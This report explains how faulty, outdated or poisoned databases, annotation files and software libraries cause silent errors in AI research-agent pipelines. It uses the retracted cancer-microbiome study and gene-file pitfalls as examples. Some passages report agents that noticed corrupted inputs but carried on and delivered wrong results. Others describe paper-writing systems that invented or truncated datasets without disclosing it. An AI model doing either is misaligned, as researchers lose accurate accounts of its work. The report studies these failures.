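# Faulty and Compromised Databases, Annotation Files and Software Libraries in AI-Driven Research

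## What does an AI research pipeline take in from outside, and how can that go wrong?

An AI research agent is a language-model system that plans an analysis, fetches data, installs and runs software, and writes up the result. Most of what it uses comes from other people. For example, an agent looking for the genes involved in a disease downloads a copy of the human genome, a file listing each gene's position in it, and several programs for sorting and counting the measurements, all from public sources. If one of these is wrong, outdated or tampered with, the agent can reach a false finding even though every program finishes normally.

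For decades, biologists, chemists and social scientists have relied on shared databases and free software that no single laboratory could check in full. AI agents work faster than people, though, and they choose which databases and programs to trust, which a person used to do.

A pipeline is the ordered chain of programs and files that turns raw data into a result. *The next paradigm in bioinformatics* (Branda, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) divides the typical agent that builds and runs a pipeline into four parts: a planning module that splits the goal into subtasks, interfaces for querying databases and running software, a memory, and a reflection step in which the system checks its own work for inconsistencies. Outside components enter mostly through the interfaces.

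### What two current systems draw on

Biomni, a biomedical agent from Stanford University, draws on 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases, according to the inventory that Huang, Zhang and colleagues published in *Biomni* (2025). They compiled it by having a language model read the 100 most recent papers in each of 25 subject categories on bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, and extract the tools and databases the work required. Human experts then checked the tools with test cases. More than 10,000 laboratories use a prototype, according to Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026).

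Given a question, Biomni picks out the components that look relevant, drafts a plan, then writes and runs code, changing the plan as results come in. For large databases with a web interface, a language model reads the database's structure and writes the query. Across eight benchmark tasks, the average run took 6 to 24 steps and used one to eight software packages, up to four specialised tools and up to three downloaded datasets. The real number of components is higher, because a package (or library, meaning reusable software that a pipeline calls) usually needs other packages, which need others in turn, and the installer fetches all of them. Any outside component that a pipeline needs, directly or indirectly, is called a dependency.

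ToolUniverse, from Harvard Medical School, is a collection of tools that researchers can attach to almost any agent. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *ToolUniverse* that it had more than 2,700 tools and over 130 ready-made workflows as of July 2026. Developers supply so many tools because they make agents better. When Gao and colleagues tested an agent on questions about biomedical databases, its accuracy with Claude Opus 4.8 as the model was 56.7% without ToolUniverse and 78.3% with it. The correct answer in such a test is presumably whatever the database holds, so the score measures whether the agent can find the record, not whether the record is right.

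The check that tools must pass before entering ToolUniverse has the same limit. For a tool that wraps an authoritative source, such as US Food and Drug Administration drug data, reviewers confirm that the tool returns the source's own records but do not re-examine the data. That seems sensible, since nobody running a tool collection could recheck a national agency's data, but it means that an error in the source reaches the agent uncorrected.

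### The running example

Suppose a researcher gives an agent sequencing files from diseased and healthy tissue and asks which genes differ in activity between the two. Cells copy their active genes into RNA, and a sequencing machine reads that RNA as millions of short fragments. The more fragments come from a gene, the more active the gene was. The agent must therefore identify which gene each fragment came from, count the fragments for each gene, and compare the counts between the two groups. To do this, it needs at least the following.

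| Component | What it does in the example | A common choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reference genome | Supplies the standard human DNA sequence on which the agent places each fragment | GRCh38 |
| Gene annotation file | Lists which stretch of the genome is which gene | A release from Ensembl |
| Alignment program | Finds the place on the genome that each fragment matches | STAR |
| Statistics library | Tests, gene by gene, whether the counts differ by more than chance would explain | DESeq2 |
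| Gene-set database | Groups genes by known function, so that a list of thousands turns into a few biological themes | Gene Ontology |
| Container image | Packs the programs and system files into one download in which the analysis runs | A Docker image |

*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for bioinformatics agents, separates input data, which belong to one experiment, from reference data, which many experiments share. Genomes, annotation files and gene-set databases are reference data. A researcher usually knows the input data well, having produced or requested them, but may never have opened the annotation file.

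Gao and colleagues work through a very similar case. The data came from airway muscle cells of four donors, with and without the steroid drug dexamethasone. One plain-language request started the whole analysis, which found 4,028 genes whose activity differed (2,211 more active, 1,817 less). The gene-set step then produced 58 biological themes, including the expected response to glucocorticoids, the class of hormones that dexamethasone imitates. But the run started from a finished table of counts, 63,677 genes by eight samples. Somebody had already chosen the genome, the annotation file and the alignment program, and the agent inherited those choices without handling the files. Even the number of rows depends on the annotation file, because such a table has a row for each gene that the file lists.

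### Error, age and tampering

A component can be wrong because somebody made a mistake. For example, a curator might label human DNA as bacterial, or a programmer might get a sign wrong in a rarely used option. Often nobody knows about the error.

Components can also become outdated. An annotation file may have been correct when it was released, but curators have since merged two genes and renamed a third. A pipeline may also combine a genome from one release with an annotation file from another, so that the positions don't match even though each file is correct by itself. Branda and colleagues argue, but did not test, that an agent querying an outdated database version is one way for a small error to spread through a chain of reasoning. Software changes too. A new release may change a default setting, so that the same code gives a different answer than it did a month earlier.

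Someone can also deliberately alter data so that its users reach a false conclusion, which is called data poisoning, or insert malicious code into a software package, as attackers have done.

Which defence works depends on the cause of the fault. A laboratory that compares its download with the publisher's original will catch a copy that someone altered on the way, but not a mistake that the publisher made. Recording exact file versions helps with outdated files but does nothing about an error that every version contains.

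A sound component used in the wrong place does the same damage as a faulty one. Fa and colleagues planted decoy files among the inputs of ten tasks, and the agent used the decoy in two of them. In one, it ran a bacterial analysis against a database of viruses. In the other, it collected every file whose name had a certain ending, including the genome of an organism that was not part of the study. Both count as honest errors, but the agent made them.

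### False results, theft and loss of access

Besides producing false results, a hostile package can copy unpublished data or steal passwords and access keys. How much it can reach depends on the agent's permissions. Biomni runs model-written code with system privileges by default, according to Scripps AI Enablement's profile of it. A malicious package loaded by that code would presumably run with the same privileges.

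Components can also become unavailable when a server shuts down, a maintainer withdraws a package, or a licence rules out the intended use. Biomni's developers warn on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, that some of the tools and databases it integrates may carry more restrictive commercial licences than Biomni itself.

False results are the main concern here. Theft and outages are serious, but they are familiar problems for anyone who runs computers, and an outage is at least easy to notice. An outage might also lead to false results, however. When Fa and colleagues corrupted input files, the agent in some tasks recognised the damage and carried on anyway, trying to work around it with other analyses or fresh downloads of reference data. An agent that finds a database offline might similarly settle for an old copy. This is a guess based on the agent's behaviour with corrupted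 files, and Fa and colleagues did not measure it.

### Why silent errors matter more than crashes

When a program crashes, it stops and prints a message, and somebody spends an afternoon finding the cause. Nobody has a reason to look for a silent error, which is a fault that changes the result while every program finishes normally.

Pipelines are prone to silent errors because most programs check a file's form but not its meaning. An alignment program will reject a genome file in the wrong format but accept a correctly formatted genome of the wrong release. Similarly, if a faulty annotation file swaps two gene names in the table given to a statistics library, the calculations will be correct but their results will be assigned to the wrong genes. Some of the corrupted files that Fa and colleagues tested were unreadable and made the tools fail, but others had a valid structure with implausible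 or scrambled contents, and pipelines could run to the end. In a task on cystic fibrosis, the agent used scrambled sample descriptions that contradicted its instructions and delivered incorrect results. They think a human practitioner would usually have recognized that such inputs were unreliable.

Rerunning the analysis is a poor safeguard. Fa and colleagues ran most tasks four times with GPT-5.2, a model now several releases old, and scored the agreement between results from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.43, so ordinary variation between runs could easily hide the effect of a bad file. For the task that matches the running example, agreement was 0.978. Agreement that high shows that the results are stable, but it is weak evidence that they are correct, because four runs that load the same faulty annotation file will agree on the same wrong genes.

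Finding the expected biology, as in the dexamethasone case, does not prove much either. A fault that affected a few hundred of the 63,677 genes could leave the results for well-known genes correct and still spoil the new finding that a laboratory decides to follow up. *BiomniBench*, an evaluation that scores an agent's whole working, addresses the related concern that wrong reasoning can produce a correct final answer by chance.

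### One fault, many studies

Scientists trust a finding more when several groups reach it separately, partly because independent mistakes are unlikely to all produce the same false result. If each of *k* studies has an independent chance *p* of reaching a particular false finding through a mistake of its own, the chance that all of them reach it is *pᵏ*. For three studies with *p* at 5%, that is 1 in 8,000.

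Now suppose all three studies use the same annotation file, which has a chance *q* of containing a fault that produces this false finding in any study that uses it. The chance that all three report the false finding is then at least *q*, so if *q* is 1%, adding more studies that use the file can never bring the risk below 1%. The percentages are invented, and real faults rarely affect every study equally, but replication still protects against errors that laboratories make separately and not against errors in the files they all download.

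*Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) describes how one deliberately falsified dataset in a public repository can lead many honest users to what look like "independent findings". In the paper's experiments, agents flagged the manipulation in only 6.0% of runs.

It is less clear whether agents make this concentration worse, since human researchers already rely on the same few genomes and packages. But 10,000 laboratories that use the same agent also start from the same list of 59 databases, and Huang and colleagues concede that building the list from recent papers could miss older methods that are still relevant. This should push users towards the same components, though that is an inference from the design, not a measured effect. Sharing also has benefits, because a widely used file has more users who might notice a fault, and one correction helps them all,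 at least in future work.

### What automation changes

Agents make analyses faster, so there will be more of them. One Biomni user uploaded more than 450 files of glucose, food and activity data and received hypotheses in 40 minutes. Jure Leskovec, the senior researcher on the project, estimates that the same job would take a person 60 hours or more. This is a developer's estimate for a single case. But if agents save similar amounts of time elsewhere, and the share of analyses that touch a faulty component stays the same, the number of false findings will grow with the number of analyses, without a matching increase in the number of people who could check them.

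Agents also choose components that no person may ever look at. Stanford HAI's *Stanford scientists build an AI lab partner* describes a workflow in which the user can review Biomni's plan and monitor its activity, but how much that helps depends on what the plan contains. Huang and colleagues show a plan for a question close to the running example, with the step "Load oncogenic gene sets for comparison". This step names neither the database nor the release, both of which a reviewer would need to know.

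The write-up can also hide flaws in the analysis. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that write whole machine-learning papers. Both sometimes invented a synthetic dataset or used only part of the one supplied, without disclosing this in the paper. Biomni's preprint contains a milder example. In a study of wearable sensors, the agent reported that body temperature rose after meals by 2.19 °C on average, and by as much as 15.56 °C in one participant. Human core temperature does not rise by 15 °C after a meal, so a loose sensor or a processing error seems far more likely. The preprint presents the variation between participants as a difference in metabolism.

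Developers offer records of the work as a remedy. Stanford University says that Biomni provides full citations and tracking, and ToolUniverse can optionally log each tool call. Luo and colleagues have evidence that records help. Their automated auditor for methodological flaws was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. However, those flaws were in how the AI system conducted its research. A log can show that an agent loaded a particular annotation file, but finding a wrong entry in that file requires checking its contents separately.

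## How do errors in reference databases turn into false findings?

Many laboratories submit entries to reference databases, and the organisations that run the databases can check only part of what they receive. Errors they miss can spread, because curators copy entries between databases and software uses old entries to label new ones.

### From one submission to many databases

The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) runs GenBank, a public archive of DNA sequences that regularly exchanges records with its European and Japanese counterparts. Laboratories submit and label their own sequences. *Terminating contamination* (Steinegger and Salzberg, 2020) describes two automatic filters that NCBI applies to submissions. One checks for synthetic DNA that laboratories attach to their samples, and the other compares the sequence with common contaminants. Comparing every genome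 with every other would catch more contamination, but doing this with the standard search program for RefSeq, a more selective collection that NCBI draws from GenBank, would take about 30,000 years of processor time.

Errors in GenBank can pass into databases that build on it, such as UniProt, a large protein database, and NR, a protein database that includes proteins predicted by software from submitted DNA. Corrections are harder to pass on. *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) reports that NR's staff usually cannot change a label because NR is partly an archive of what authors submitted. People also copy labels without recording their source, which makes it practically impossible to find and fix the copies.

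Dumitras and Pop give the example of *Gemmiger formicilis*, a gut bacterium, in *Toward a “Poisoner’s Handbook” for Biological Databases*. The sequence of its 16S gene, which microbiologists use to identify bacteria, entered the NCBI database in 2008. Around 2012 or 2013, the entry was mislabeled as belonging to the alpha-proteobacteria, a group to which the bacterium is not closely related. Other 16S databases adopted the label, and scientists at meetings began remarking on how many alpha-proteobacteria they were finding in human stool. NCBI's label was corrected before the error affected published results, but a US taxonomy website still listed the old classification in April 2026. If an AI agent finds the same classification in two databases, the match may not be independent confirmation, because both may contain the same copied error.

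### DNA under the wrong name

A database is contaminated when it records material from one organism or source as belonging to another. This often starts in the laboratory, because a sequencing machine reads whatever DNA is in the tube, including traces from the reagents, other samples in the same run and the people who prepared the sample. When software assembles the resulting fragments into longer stretches, the foreign DNA typically ends up in short, separate pieces labelled as the organism that the laboratory meant to sequence.

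Steinegger and Salzberg searched for such pieces with a program called Conterminator. They divided organisms into five broad groups, including animals, plants and fungi, and looked for stretches of at least 100 letters that matched a genome from another group with at least 90% identity. Organisms so distantly related should almost never match that closely. If a piece shorter than 20,000 letters matched a longer one from another group, they treated the shorter piece as the contaminant.

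One paper reported 2,161,746 contaminated sequences in GenBank (0.54% of entries) and 114,035 in RefSeq (0.34%), though its abstract swaps the two counts. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search excluded viruses and could not detect contamination within a group, such as human DNA in a mouse genome. Even well-studied genomes had errors. About 18,000 DNA letters at the end of an alternative version of part of human chromosome 10 appear to come from a bacterium, and the reference genome of the worm *C. elegans* contains about 4,000 letters of *E. coli* DNA.

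Contamination can also add nonexistent proteins to databases. Steinegger and Salzberg found 185 nearly identical "bacterial" proteins listed under species from very different branches of the bacterial kingdom. The DNA behind all 185 matches the sheep genome, and software had translated it into proteins during routine annotation. A biologist unaware of this might conclude that a protein so well preserved across such distantly related species must be essential to bacteria.

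Contamination can also hide an organism. Dumitras and Pop give the example of *Mycoplasma*, a genus of bacteria whose DNA another researcher found in human genome sequences. Many diagnostic tests begin by discarding every sequence that matches the human genome. If the human reference contains *Mycoplasma* DNA, a test for *Mycoplasma* may discard the sequences it is meant to detect.

Some of this has since been cleaned up. The team behind the turkey genome, the most contaminated in RefSeq, removed all the contaminated pieces after Steinegger and Salzberg contacted them. But the overall share does not seem to be falling. *Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX* reports a screen of GenBank's genomes as of April 2023 that found 36.8 billion letters of suspected contamination. This was 0.16% of the letters and 1.30% of the sequences, and it included more than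 2.9 million annotated proteins. The two surveys used different methods, so comparing them does not show that contamination more than doubled after 2020. Within the newer survey, the contaminated percentage stayed steady over time, so the total grew with the database.

### The right protein with the wrong function

A misannotated sequence has the wrong label, even though the sequence itself may be correct. Laboratories have tested only a tiny fraction of known proteins. For the rest, software usually finds a similar protein and copies its label.

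Schnoes and colleagues measured how often this goes wrong for 37 families of enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) whose functions laboratories had already established. They collected 7,255 sequences that carried the name of one of these functions in four databases. Each sequence had to pass four tests:

1. It had to resemble the broad superfamily to which the enzyme belongs.
2. It had to resemble the specific family.
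3. It had to contain the amino acids that the reaction needs.
4. It had to score above a threshold set for that family.

In Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that experts curate by hand, the error rate was close to 0% for most families. In NR, KEGG (a database of metabolic pathways) and TrEMBL (the automatically labelled part of UniProt), average error rates ranged from 3% to over 60% depending on the superfamily. For 10 of the 37 families, more than 80% of the labels were wrong in at least one database.

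The tests seem reliable. Schnoes and colleagues searched the literature for experiments that contradicted their classifications and found them for only six of 1,155 sequences they had classed as misannotated. Other researchers later tested 27 proteins in the laboratory, and the results agreed with the classifications for 26.

In 85% of the errors in NR, the label named a specific reaction when the evidence showed only that the protein belonged to a broad group or resembled a certain enzyme. For example, one sequence labelled as mandelate racemase probably carries out a different reaction, and 11 very similar sequences have the same label. Schnoes and colleagues think the error probably spread by copying. Almost none of the relevant sequences submitted to NR in 1993 had wrong labels, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005. When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked 111 wrong entries,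 only three had a corrected label.

These families are harder to label than most because each has close relatives that carry out different reactions, so the rates do not apply to proteins in general. The data are also more than 20 years old. But a newer laboratory study, *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, also suggests that errors are common in one enzyme class. It tested 122 representative sequences and concluded, partly from sequence comparisons, that at least 78% of the class may be mislabeled.

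Copying between databases can also introduce new errors. Each enzyme has a classification number with several parts, and curators leave the last parts blank when they do not know the exact reaction. *ENZYMAP* cites a study of 135 *E. coli* genes with partial numbers in KEGG. The database had assigned 58 of the genes to the wrong reactions because it treated the blanks as a match for reactions that shared the rest of the number.

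In the running example, wrong labels in the gene-set database could change the biological themes the agent reports, even if every earlier step was correct. The risk is probably lower for human genes, which curators have studied closely, than for the genes of a newly sequenced bacterium.

### The cancer microbiome

The best-documented case of a large false finding from a contaminated database began in March 2020, when Poore, Kopylova and colleagues reported in *Nature* that microbial DNA could tell types of cancer apart (*Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, 2020). They searched for microbial genetic material in 18,116 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US collection of tumour data covering 33 types of cancer, and trained machine-learning models on the counts. Most models were 95 to 100% accurate, and signatures in blood remained predictive for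 patients with early-stage cancer, which suggested a new kind of blood test. Other papers cited the study 610 times, and it was key to the founding of the company Micronoma, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA to cancer* (2024).

Some of the microbes looked odd. For example, the most important one for identifying a cancer of the adrenal gland was a virus that infects shrimp. *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the data and found two separate faults.

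**Human DNA counted as bacterial.** Almost all the DNA in a tumour sample is human, so Poore and colleagues started with the reads (the short fragments that a sequencing machine produces) that the Atlas had failed to place on the human genome. When Gihawi and colleagues checked these reads against a newer, more complete human genome, they found that an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million per sample were human, depending on the type of cancer.

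Poore and colleagues compared the remaining reads with 59,974 microbial genomes using Kraken, a program that looks for exact matches of at least 31 letters. Many of these genomes were drafts, and some drafts contained human DNA under a bacterial name. The collection did not include the human genome, so a human read that matched one of these stretches had no correct entry to match. For bladder cancer, the original study reported an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per sample, while Gihawi and colleagues found 36.

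They also reproduced the error in a single bladder tumour. They compared its unplaced reads with all 10,270 *Streptococcus* genomes in GenBank as of 2016, and about 1.43 million read pairs matched. When they checked these pairs against the human genome, 98.1% were human. When they added the human genome to the collection and ran the same reads again, the *Streptococcus* count fell to 10,792.

A very small error rate is enough to cause this kind of problem. Suppose that a sample contains one billion human reads and that 0.01% of them wrongly match bacteria:

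1,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100,000 false bacterial reads

In the bladder samples, the 20 most common genera averaged between 10 and 447 reads each, or fewer than 9,000 in total. If these were the only genuine bacterial reads, 100,000 false ones would make up more than 90% of all reads labelled as bacterial. In a stool sample with 500 million genuine bacterial reads, the same 100,000 errors would make up only 0.02%. One billion reads per sample is a realistic order of magnitude, since the whole-genome samples in the Atlas average about 540 million, according to *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (Ge, Lu and colleagues, 2024).

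Poore and colleagues trained their models on normalised counts, which they had adjusted to remove differences between batches of samples. Gihawi and colleagues found that this normalisation had given some cancers distinctive values where the raw data contained no information.

The shrimp virus is the clearest example. In the raw data, 17,624 of 17,625 samples had no reads from it, and the remaining sample had two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of the adrenal cancer had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 samples of other cancers had a value that low. A model could therefore identify most of these adrenal tumours with a single cutoff, although no sample of this cancer contained the virus.

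To see how far this effect went, Gihawi and colleagues selected a part of the raw table in which every count was zero, so it contained nothing a model could use to tell cancers apart. They then replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalised values and trained models with the original study's code. Across 32 cancer types, the models correctly recognised a median of 94% of tumours of the target type and correctly excluded a median of 90% of the others. Fourteen of the 32 performed at least as well as the original models. Gihawi and colleagues could not determine exactly where the normalisation had gone wrong, but suggested that information about cancer type had leaked into it.

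### How much was the database's fault?

The original team defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They searched the original Kraken collection with Conterminator and found human sequence in only 0.97% of the genomes. When they removed every genus with an affected genome, the models performed about as well as before. They attributed the excess reads mainly to the older human genome used as a filter, and pointed out that the newer one did not exist at the time of the original work.

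Gihawi and colleagues changed both the filter and the database in their main comparison, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. But the experiment on the single bladder tumour used the same reads throughout and changed only the database. The false *Streptococcus* reads appeared only because the bacterial genomes contained human DNA, the filter let human reads through, and the reference collection had no human genome. The first was an error in the database, and the other two were properties of the pipeline.

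Contamination is also a bigger problem than the figure of 0.97% suggests. Ge and colleagues explain that the human DNA in bacterial genomes usually comes from sequences that occur many times in the human genome. If a bacterial genome contains just one of these sequences, tens or even hundreds of thousands of human reads from a sample may match it. Conterminator also misses some contamination. In the second, smaller collection from the 2020 study, it found 114 contaminated genomes, while a more sensitive method developed by Sepich-Poore and colleagues found 229.

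They also simulated samples containing only human DNA and found that about 0.003% of the reads matched the microbial genomes in that smaller collection, which they considered negligible. But at the sequencing depth used in the calculation above, 0.003% would be 30,000 false reads, more than three times the combined total for the 20 most common genera in the bladder samples.

The near-perfect accuracy came mainly from the data processing, since the experiment with zeros produced it without any microbial reads. Sepich-Poore and colleagues replied that cancer type was not an input to the normalisation, and that models trained on raw counts within a single sequencing centre performed about as well as models trained on normalised ones. This suggests that the raw counts contained some information about cancer type, but that information may not have been microbial, because most of the large raw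 counts came from human reads. The comparison also doesn't explain how models could distinguish 32 cancers using a table of zeros.

*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024. The notice says that some findings are affected and that "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction, but Rob Knight, who led the work, maintained that the major conclusions were true, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* reports.

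### What happened to the finding afterwards

More than a dozen other studies had downloaded the published data. Most used the normalised values and so inherited both faults without having run Kraken or the normalisation themselves. A study that compared breast tumours from Asian, Black and white women used the raw counts and inherited only the inflated numbers. Another used the normalised values to predict survival in breast cancer, and its model included *Methanothermus*, a microbe from very hot deep-sea vents. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew their own study of prognosis and drug response (*Retraction Note*) after they reanalysed their data and could not reproduce the results. The journal *iMeta* issued an *Expression of Concern* (2024) about another study, on the adrenal cancer.

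Ge and colleagues extended the reanalysis to 5,734 whole genomes from 25 types of cancer. Half of the original counts they compared were at least 56 times too high. They found known associations, such as high counts of human papillomavirus in 50 of 64 cervical tumours, which suggests that their methods were not too strict to detect real microbes. But they found no evidence of a microbial community specific to any type of cancer.

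They also found the same kind of error, on a smaller scale, in a separate study of fungi in cancer. In one sample, over 54 million reads matched the genome of the fungus *Trichosporon asahii*, and 99.99% of them matched the same 80-letter stretch. Fifty-eight of those letters were identical to a synthetic sequence used in sequencing. False matches to another fungus, *Malassezia globosa*, came from human DNA in its reference genome, and NCBI removed the contaminated pieces in December 2023.

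Several researchers worked on both reanalyses of the Atlas, so evidence from other patients is useful. *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer* (Gihawi, Wood and colleagues, 2025) covers 8,908 patients with 22 types of cancer from Genomics England, a British sequencing programme. Only colorectal tumours had clearly distinct microbial communities. This supports a link between microbes and some cancers, but contradicts the original claim that nearly every type has its own microbial signature.

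### Crystals that cannot exist

Chemistry databases have a comparable problem. Metal-organic frameworks are porous crystals made of metal atoms joined by carbon-based molecules. Researchers use computer simulations to search large databases of them for useful materials. *Hunting Structural Demons in Digital Reticular Chemistry* (Chung and Lah, 2026) cites recent studies that found more than half of the top-performing candidates in major searches are chemically invalid.

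Experiments on synthesized crystals often leave the positions of some atoms uncertain or missing. Errors arise when someone converts this incomplete data into the fully specified file that a simulation needs. For example, *LitMOF* (2025), which describes a language-model system for correcting such databases, mentions that the entry NORYUS has no hydrogen atoms in a widely used collection. Crystals designed on a computer are complete from the start but may contain metals in implausible oxidation states.

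An oxidation state is the charge chemists assign to an atom according to its bonds. Each metal usually has only a few oxidation states, so a program can calculate the one a structure implies and flag it if it is implausible. A missing hydrogen atom can change the calculated state by one, so the check is useful for both experimental and designed structures. It will not catch a wrong structure that still implies a plausible oxidation state.

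The high error rate among top candidates may partly result from the search itself. Suppose that 10% of the structures in a database are wrong, and that a wrong structure is nine times as likely as a correct one to reach the top of the ranking, perhaps because missing atoms make its pores look larger. Half of the top candidates will then be wrong:

(0.10 × 9) ÷ (0.10 × 9 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.5

These numbers are invented, but they show why a database with a low error rate can still lead to a high error rate in the results researchers care about. When a chemist or an agent selects the best 20 materials from 100,000, they also select for errors that make a material look good.

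Models trained on these databases face the same risk. A model that learns to predict a material's performance from its structure will treat simulations of impossible crystals as real examples. It may then recommend new materials with the same impossible features. If its developers test it on other entries from the same database, it may score well for accurately predicting faulty simulations. One remedy is to repair the data before training. LitMOF's developers built a database of 120,419 structures this way, correcting faulty structures and leaving out those they could not fully repair.

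### Errors learned in training

If an agent looks up labels in a database, a curator can fix a wrong label and the next lookup will be correct. But the fix does not correct a model that has already learned from the wrong label. Someone has to retrain the model or remove the error another way.

Protein and genome models are trained on the same public collections that contain the errors described above. Contamination can affect even a model trained only on sequences. For example, the model might learn that the false protein from sheep DNA is common in bacteria. Misannotation cannot affect such a model directly, because its training data contain no functional labels, but it can affect a model trained on those labels to predict what proteins do. If most wrong labels are too specific, as Schnoes and colleagues found for enzymes, the model may learn to name an exact reaction when the evidence supports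 only a broad group.

Predictions can then enter the databases. UniProt, for instance, includes protein names predicted by a language model called ProtNLM. These names are useful when nothing else is known about a protein, but a later model trained without distinguishing them from laboratory results learns partly from ProtNLM's predictions.

Errors can build up when software copies labels from existing database entries to new ones. Suppose that 20% of the labels in a database are wrong, and that the software makes a further mistake in 10% of the cases it copies. The share of wrong labels among the new entries is then 1 − (0.80 × 0.90), or 28%. If the next round copies only from these entries, the share rises to about 35%. This assumes that nobody corrects any labels and that a new mistake never happens to restore the right one. In 2009, Schnoes and colleagues recommended keeping a record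 of how each label was obtained, which would let developers leave out the predicted ones.

The cancer case is measured evidence that models can learn a fault in their data. Models trained on what had been a table of zeros scored well because they had learned the pattern created by normalisation. These models were small and built for one task, and the fault came from processing, so the result does not show how much database errors harm large protein or genome models. Dumitras and Pop, who are also concerned about deliberate falsification, think the effect of data errors on the accuracy of biological software still needs systematic research.

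Measuring that effect requires test data without the same errors. If a model predicts the wrong function for a protein and the database contains the same wrong label, an ordinary benchmark will count the prediction as correct. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem, but new sequences arrive faster than laboratories can test them. The enzyme study described earlier had to test 122 proteins to examine a single class.

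## How can an annotation file change a result without raising an error?

In the running example, a counting program uses the annotation file to assign each RNA fragment to a gene. The file contains positions and names but no measurements, so the program has little to check the file against.

### One line of a gene file

Most gene files are in GTF, a format in which each line describes one feature of the genome in nine columns. GENCODE, the project that supplies Ensembl's human gene annotation, gives the entry for the gene C2CD4C as an example.

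| Column | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Chromosome | chr19 | The gene lies on chromosome 19 |
| Source | HAVANA | The team of curators who annotated it by hand |
| Feature | gene | The line describes a whole gene, and other lines describe its parts |
| Start | 405438 | Lowest position, counting from 1 |
| End | 409170 | Highest position, which is still part of the gene |
| Score | . | Unused |
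| Strand | - | The gene runs from higher positions to lower ones |
| Phase | . | Applies only to protein-coding stretches |
| Attributes | gene_id "ENSG00000183186.7", gene_name "C2CD4C" and others | Identifiers, the type of gene, and how well curators have checked it |

The gene C2CD4C has two exons (the stretches that remain in the finished RNA), and each has its own line in the annotation file. A typical counting program counts a fragment toward a gene if the fragment overlaps any of the gene's exons.

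None of the nine columns records which version of the genome the positions refer to. The file's header can name the version, but GENCODE's own sample script for reading the file skips the header.

### Positions on the wrong genome

Geneticists call each version of the reference genome a build. The two human builds in common use are GRCh37 and the newer GRCh38. Adding or removing DNA in one place moves everything after it, so the same gene can have different positions in the two builds.

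PIK3CA, a gene often mutated in cancer, starts near position 178,866,000 on chromosome 3 in GRCh37. In GRCh38 it starts about 282,000 letters further along, a shift of roughly three times the gene's length. If an agent aligns its fragments to GRCh38 but counts them with a GRCh37 file, the counting program will assign fragments from PIK3CA to whatever gene the old file lists at that position, or to no gene. The positions are valid and the chromosomes have the same names in both builds, so the program raises no error. An unusually large share of fragments that match no gene would be a warning sign, but only if somebody checks that figure.

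A smaller mismatch can affect a single gene. Zhao and Zhang (2015), in *A comprehensive evaluation of ensembl, RefSeq, and UCSC annotations*, counted fragments from a liver sample with two annotation files. RefSeq's file put the gene PECAM1 on chromosome 17, and they counted 1,068 fragments for it. Ensembl's file put the gene on HG183_PATCH, a separate sequence missing from their copy of the genome, and they counted none. A biologist who saw only the Ensembl result might conclude that the gene was inactive in the liver.

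Mismatched chromosome names cause the same kind of loss. Ensembl's *GFF/GTF File Format* allows names with or without the prefix "chr", so one file may have "chr19" where another has "19". If no names match, the mistake is obvious because every count is zero, but a partial match is harder to notice. For example, a script might add "chr" to every name in an Ensembl file, which turns the mitochondrial chromosome "MT" into "chrMT". GENCODE calls it "chrM", so the mitochondrial genes would have zero counts while the rest of the table looked normal.

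### Counting from 0 or from 1

Coordinates in GTF files start at 1 and include the end position, while those in BED, another common format, start at 0 and exclude it. The 1000th base of a sequence is therefore 1000–1000 in GTF and 999–1000 in BED. The length of an interval is end − start + 1 in GTF, but end − start in BED.

GENCODE places the start codon of C2CD4C, the three letters where its protein begins, at 408359–408361. In a BED file, the same numbers cover only two letters, because the range leaves out the letter at 408359. The correct BED entry is 408358–408361.

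In the running example this mistake would hardly matter, since almost every fragment that overlaps an exon would still overlap it with one letter missing. But the mistake can ruin an analysis that translates genes into proteins, because cells read protein-coding DNA three letters at a time. If a gene runs forwards, the lowest-numbered letter of its coding stretch is read first, so losing it shifts every later group of three and makes most of the predicted protein wrong. C2CD4C runs backwards and its coding stretch lies in one exon, so the same mistake removes only the last letter. Someone who tested a conversion script on this gene could easily miss the fault.

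A single-letter mutation copied from GTF to BED as 1000–1000 has a length of zero, so a program that searches the region may report that it found nothing.

### Identifiers that no longer match

After counting, the agent has to match the genes in its table to other files, such as lists of genes in each pathway. GENCODE adds a version number to each identifier, so a script that looks for exact matches will treat ENSG00000183186.7 and ENSG00000183186 as different genes. Many scripts drop the unmatched rows without a message.

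Removing everything after the dot fixes most of these cases but creates a problem for a few genes that lie on both the X and Y chromosomes. GENCODE marks the Y copy by adding "_PAR_Y" after the version number. Without that ending, the two copies have the same identifier, and a script may merge them or overwrite one with the other.

Names also change when researchers learn more about a gene. *The importance of being the HGNC* gives the example of IGJ. The HGNC, the committee that approves human gene names, renamed it JCHAIN because the old name wrongly suggested that the gene codes for an antibody-type protein. IGJ in an outdated pathway list will not match JCHAIN in a count table unless the software treats them as the same gene.

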